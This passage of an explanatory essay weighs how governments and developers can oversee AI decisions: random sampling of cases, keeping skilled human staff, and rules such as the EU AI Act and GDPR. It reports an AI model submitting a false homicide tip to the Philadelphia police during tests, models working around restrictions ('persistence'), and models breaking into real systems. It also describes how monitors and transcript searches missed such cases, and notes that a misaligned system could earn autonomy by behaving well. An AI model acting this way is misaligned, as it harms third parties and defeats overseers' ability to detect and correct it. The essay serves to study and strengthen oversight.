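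If 4% of staff leave the profession each year, only 54% of recruits remain after 15 years. The country therefore has to recruit about 185 people a year and keep about 2,100 in ordinary jobs as they work toward senior posts. That is a lot of people to supply 40 officials, but few compared with a whole workforce. If each costs $20,000 a year more than the AI that could replace them, the total is about $42 million a year.

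These jobs have to teach the right skill. Future security officers would need to investigate some break-ins without AI, and future launch officers would need to interpret raw radar data. Fifteen years of approving an AI's conclusions might count as experience without preparing anyone to question them. An agency could test its staff by switching off its AI for three days and measuring how long they take to get services running safely.

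The people who do this ordinary work could also reveal faults that no reviewer would recognise, because their results can be compared with the AI's without working out what was wrong with any single decision. Suppose an agency randomly assigns 10,000 cases to people and a million to AI, and 2% of the human decisions turn out badly, compared with 2.5% of the AI's. Chance would typically move the human figure by only about 0.14 percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain the 0.5-point gap.

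Such a gap might only mean that the AI is worse at the job. The comparison could also miss a hidden aim, because an AI that is much better than people at ordinary decisions could do some deliberate harm and still have the better average. And an agency can only compare the outcomes it records, so payment figures wouldn't show that a system setting perfect pension payments was also leaking personal data.

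### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model falsely indicated on the form that the sender might have information about a murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

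CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police had not known about the tip until then, and they found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a token or fee that protected data. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. The form was a public tip form, which no sensible list of critical decisions would have included, so a safeguard made up only of critical roles would have missed its submission.

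People reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed it too. Anthropic's search for other incidents that summer covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task. If people had read 2,000 chosen at random from that many, they would have had about a 1 in 240,000 chance of opening any particular one.

But random reading is much better at catching a habit than a single act. Anthropic attributed most of its October cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. If this happened in one transcript in 1,000, then 2,000 reviews would have had a 45% chance of finding an example. Staff could then have searched for other things a persistent model might do, such as submitting forms.

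Software can search far more material than people can, but only for what someone has told it to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. An AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the break-ins. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material to share with the evaluator METR.

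After that, Anthropic searched the 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, which found no other case as severe. But a search for break-ins could easily miss the use of an ordinary web form. Preparing for an outside evaluator also exposed a gap in the company's own search, which is a good reason to require outside reviews.

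A check before the action would have been the quickest remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That might not have stopped the false tip, because the model's task already involved live web pages. A narrower rule that paused every test before it sent a form to a real organisation, and showed the form to a person, probably would have. Few people would knowingly approve an invented murder tip, but a reviewer who had already approved hundreds of harmless forms that day might not read it closely.

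Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reported that Anthropic had found the October cases in a review that began in July. The company took the blunter measure of cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could monitor and control its agents.

The police might have raised the alarm themselves if they had known that the tip came from an AI. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that once agents act on the open internet, the organisation that deployed them cannot implement some of the necessary controls. If Anthropic's tests had carried a label with the company's name and a contact address, the website's staff could have reported the tip in July, provided they had looked at their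 spam.

### What existing rules cover

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to stop the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act identifies high-risk systems mainly by their use, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control or running critical infrastructure. These areas are fixed in advance, as in the concentrated strategy, but they are so broad that people would oversee millions of everyday decisions.

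The Act doesn't apply to purely military AI or to most research and testing before a system goes on the market. Article 14 therefore doesn't cover two of the areas where one mistake could do the most harm, although separate rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. The Act also requires organisations to choose competent overseers, but it doesn't require them to preserve the jobs in which people would gain that competence.

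Article 14 may not yet bind many of the systems it covers. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite a more basic criticism by Green, who argues that people can't do the oversight such policies require, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Green would therefore shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Kandikatla and Radeljić would match the form of oversight to the risk. People would take part in decisions in high-risk and medium-risk uses, and would monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable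 way to save effort, but it depends on rating the risk correctly beforehand, and a routine test on random web pages would probably have been rated low-risk.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) follows something closer to the broad strategy. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, but in the first two cases the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by having a clerk sign off the result.

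In effect, Article 22 lets the people affected choose which decisions a person reviews, and they often know when something is wrong. If 5,000 decisions are wrong, 2% of the people affected ask for a review, and reviewers notice 30% of the mistakes, they will find about 30. The random sample would find about three, though reviewers would also have to handle appeals from people the AI had treated correctly. But some harms produce no complaint. A fraudster won't appeal against an improper payment, and a change to how an AI model is trained affects nobody in particular on the day it happens.

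The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes closest to a mixed design. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people can't approve every action. They recommend human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and list reviewing actions in batches as one available method. Singapore's own framework, which they cite, calls on organisations to define approval points for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits.

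The Consensus has no legal force. It would also let agents earn more autonomy by proving reliable, which a misaligned system could do by behaving well for long enough. Bengio and colleagues say that their measures address malfunctioning, compromised or misused agents. These measures don't cover agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as engineered, which is the danger a hedge against undetected misalignment has to cover.

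### Whether the money would stretch

A mixed design could leave both of its parts with too few hours. If the government moves 2,000 of its 10,000 hours to sampling, it can spend 80 hours instead of 100 on each of its 100 most dangerous decisions. Suppose this lowers the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.47. If those decisions carry 60% of the harm, the share of all harm prevented falls by 1.8 percentage points. Sampling that prevents about two-thirds of the harm from common faults makes up the loss if such faults cause at least 3% of all harm.

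That is a low bar, and the sample doesn't have to grow as AI use grows. If the AI makes ten million decisions instead of one million, 2,000 reviews still have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.5% of decisions. Doubling the sample would raise the chance only to 99.8%, so there is little reason to keep taking hours from the critical roles to enlarge it.

The worry about money is justified for small agencies. One that can afford only 200 reviews has a 26% chance of finding the same fault, and might do better to spend everything on its critical decisions. But many agencies will use the same AI model, with the same faults. If ten of them each reviewed 200 decisions and shared what they found, together they would have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

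Budgets also shrink over time, and cuts to sampling are easy to justify because it may find nothing for years. A fee on AI decisions would fund it separately. At $50 an hour, 2,000 one-hour reviews cost $100,000, or ten cents for each of the million decisions. The critical roles and the ordinary human jobs also need protected budgets, since a finance ministry could cut either for years before anyone noticed the damage.

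### Reviews that come too late

Reviewers may also reach a sampled decision too late to undo it, which is mainly a reason to review quickly. In the earlier example, the AI made 5,000 wrong decisions a year, so each month between sampling a decision and reviewing it adds more than 400 wrong decisions. If an agency saves its whole sample for an annual audit, it prevents none of that year's harm.

An agency can also make more decisions reversible. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals for AI agents with an "undo" function, including one from Google Cloud that groups an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. A bank could achieve a similar effect by holding large payments for three days. The hold protects the sampled payments only if reviewers finish in that time, and it protects the rest only if someone freezes them after reviewers find a problem in the sample.

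Neither remedy is enough for decisions that would do immediate, permanent damage, so these need a standing human role and shouldn't depend on random sampling. The harder cases are decisions that seem reversible but may not be. An agency can repay a family four months after wrongly stopping its benefits, but the family may have lost its home by then. If sampling turns up such a case, the agency should have a person approve that kind of decision before it takes effect, even though it wasn't on the original list of critical decisions.
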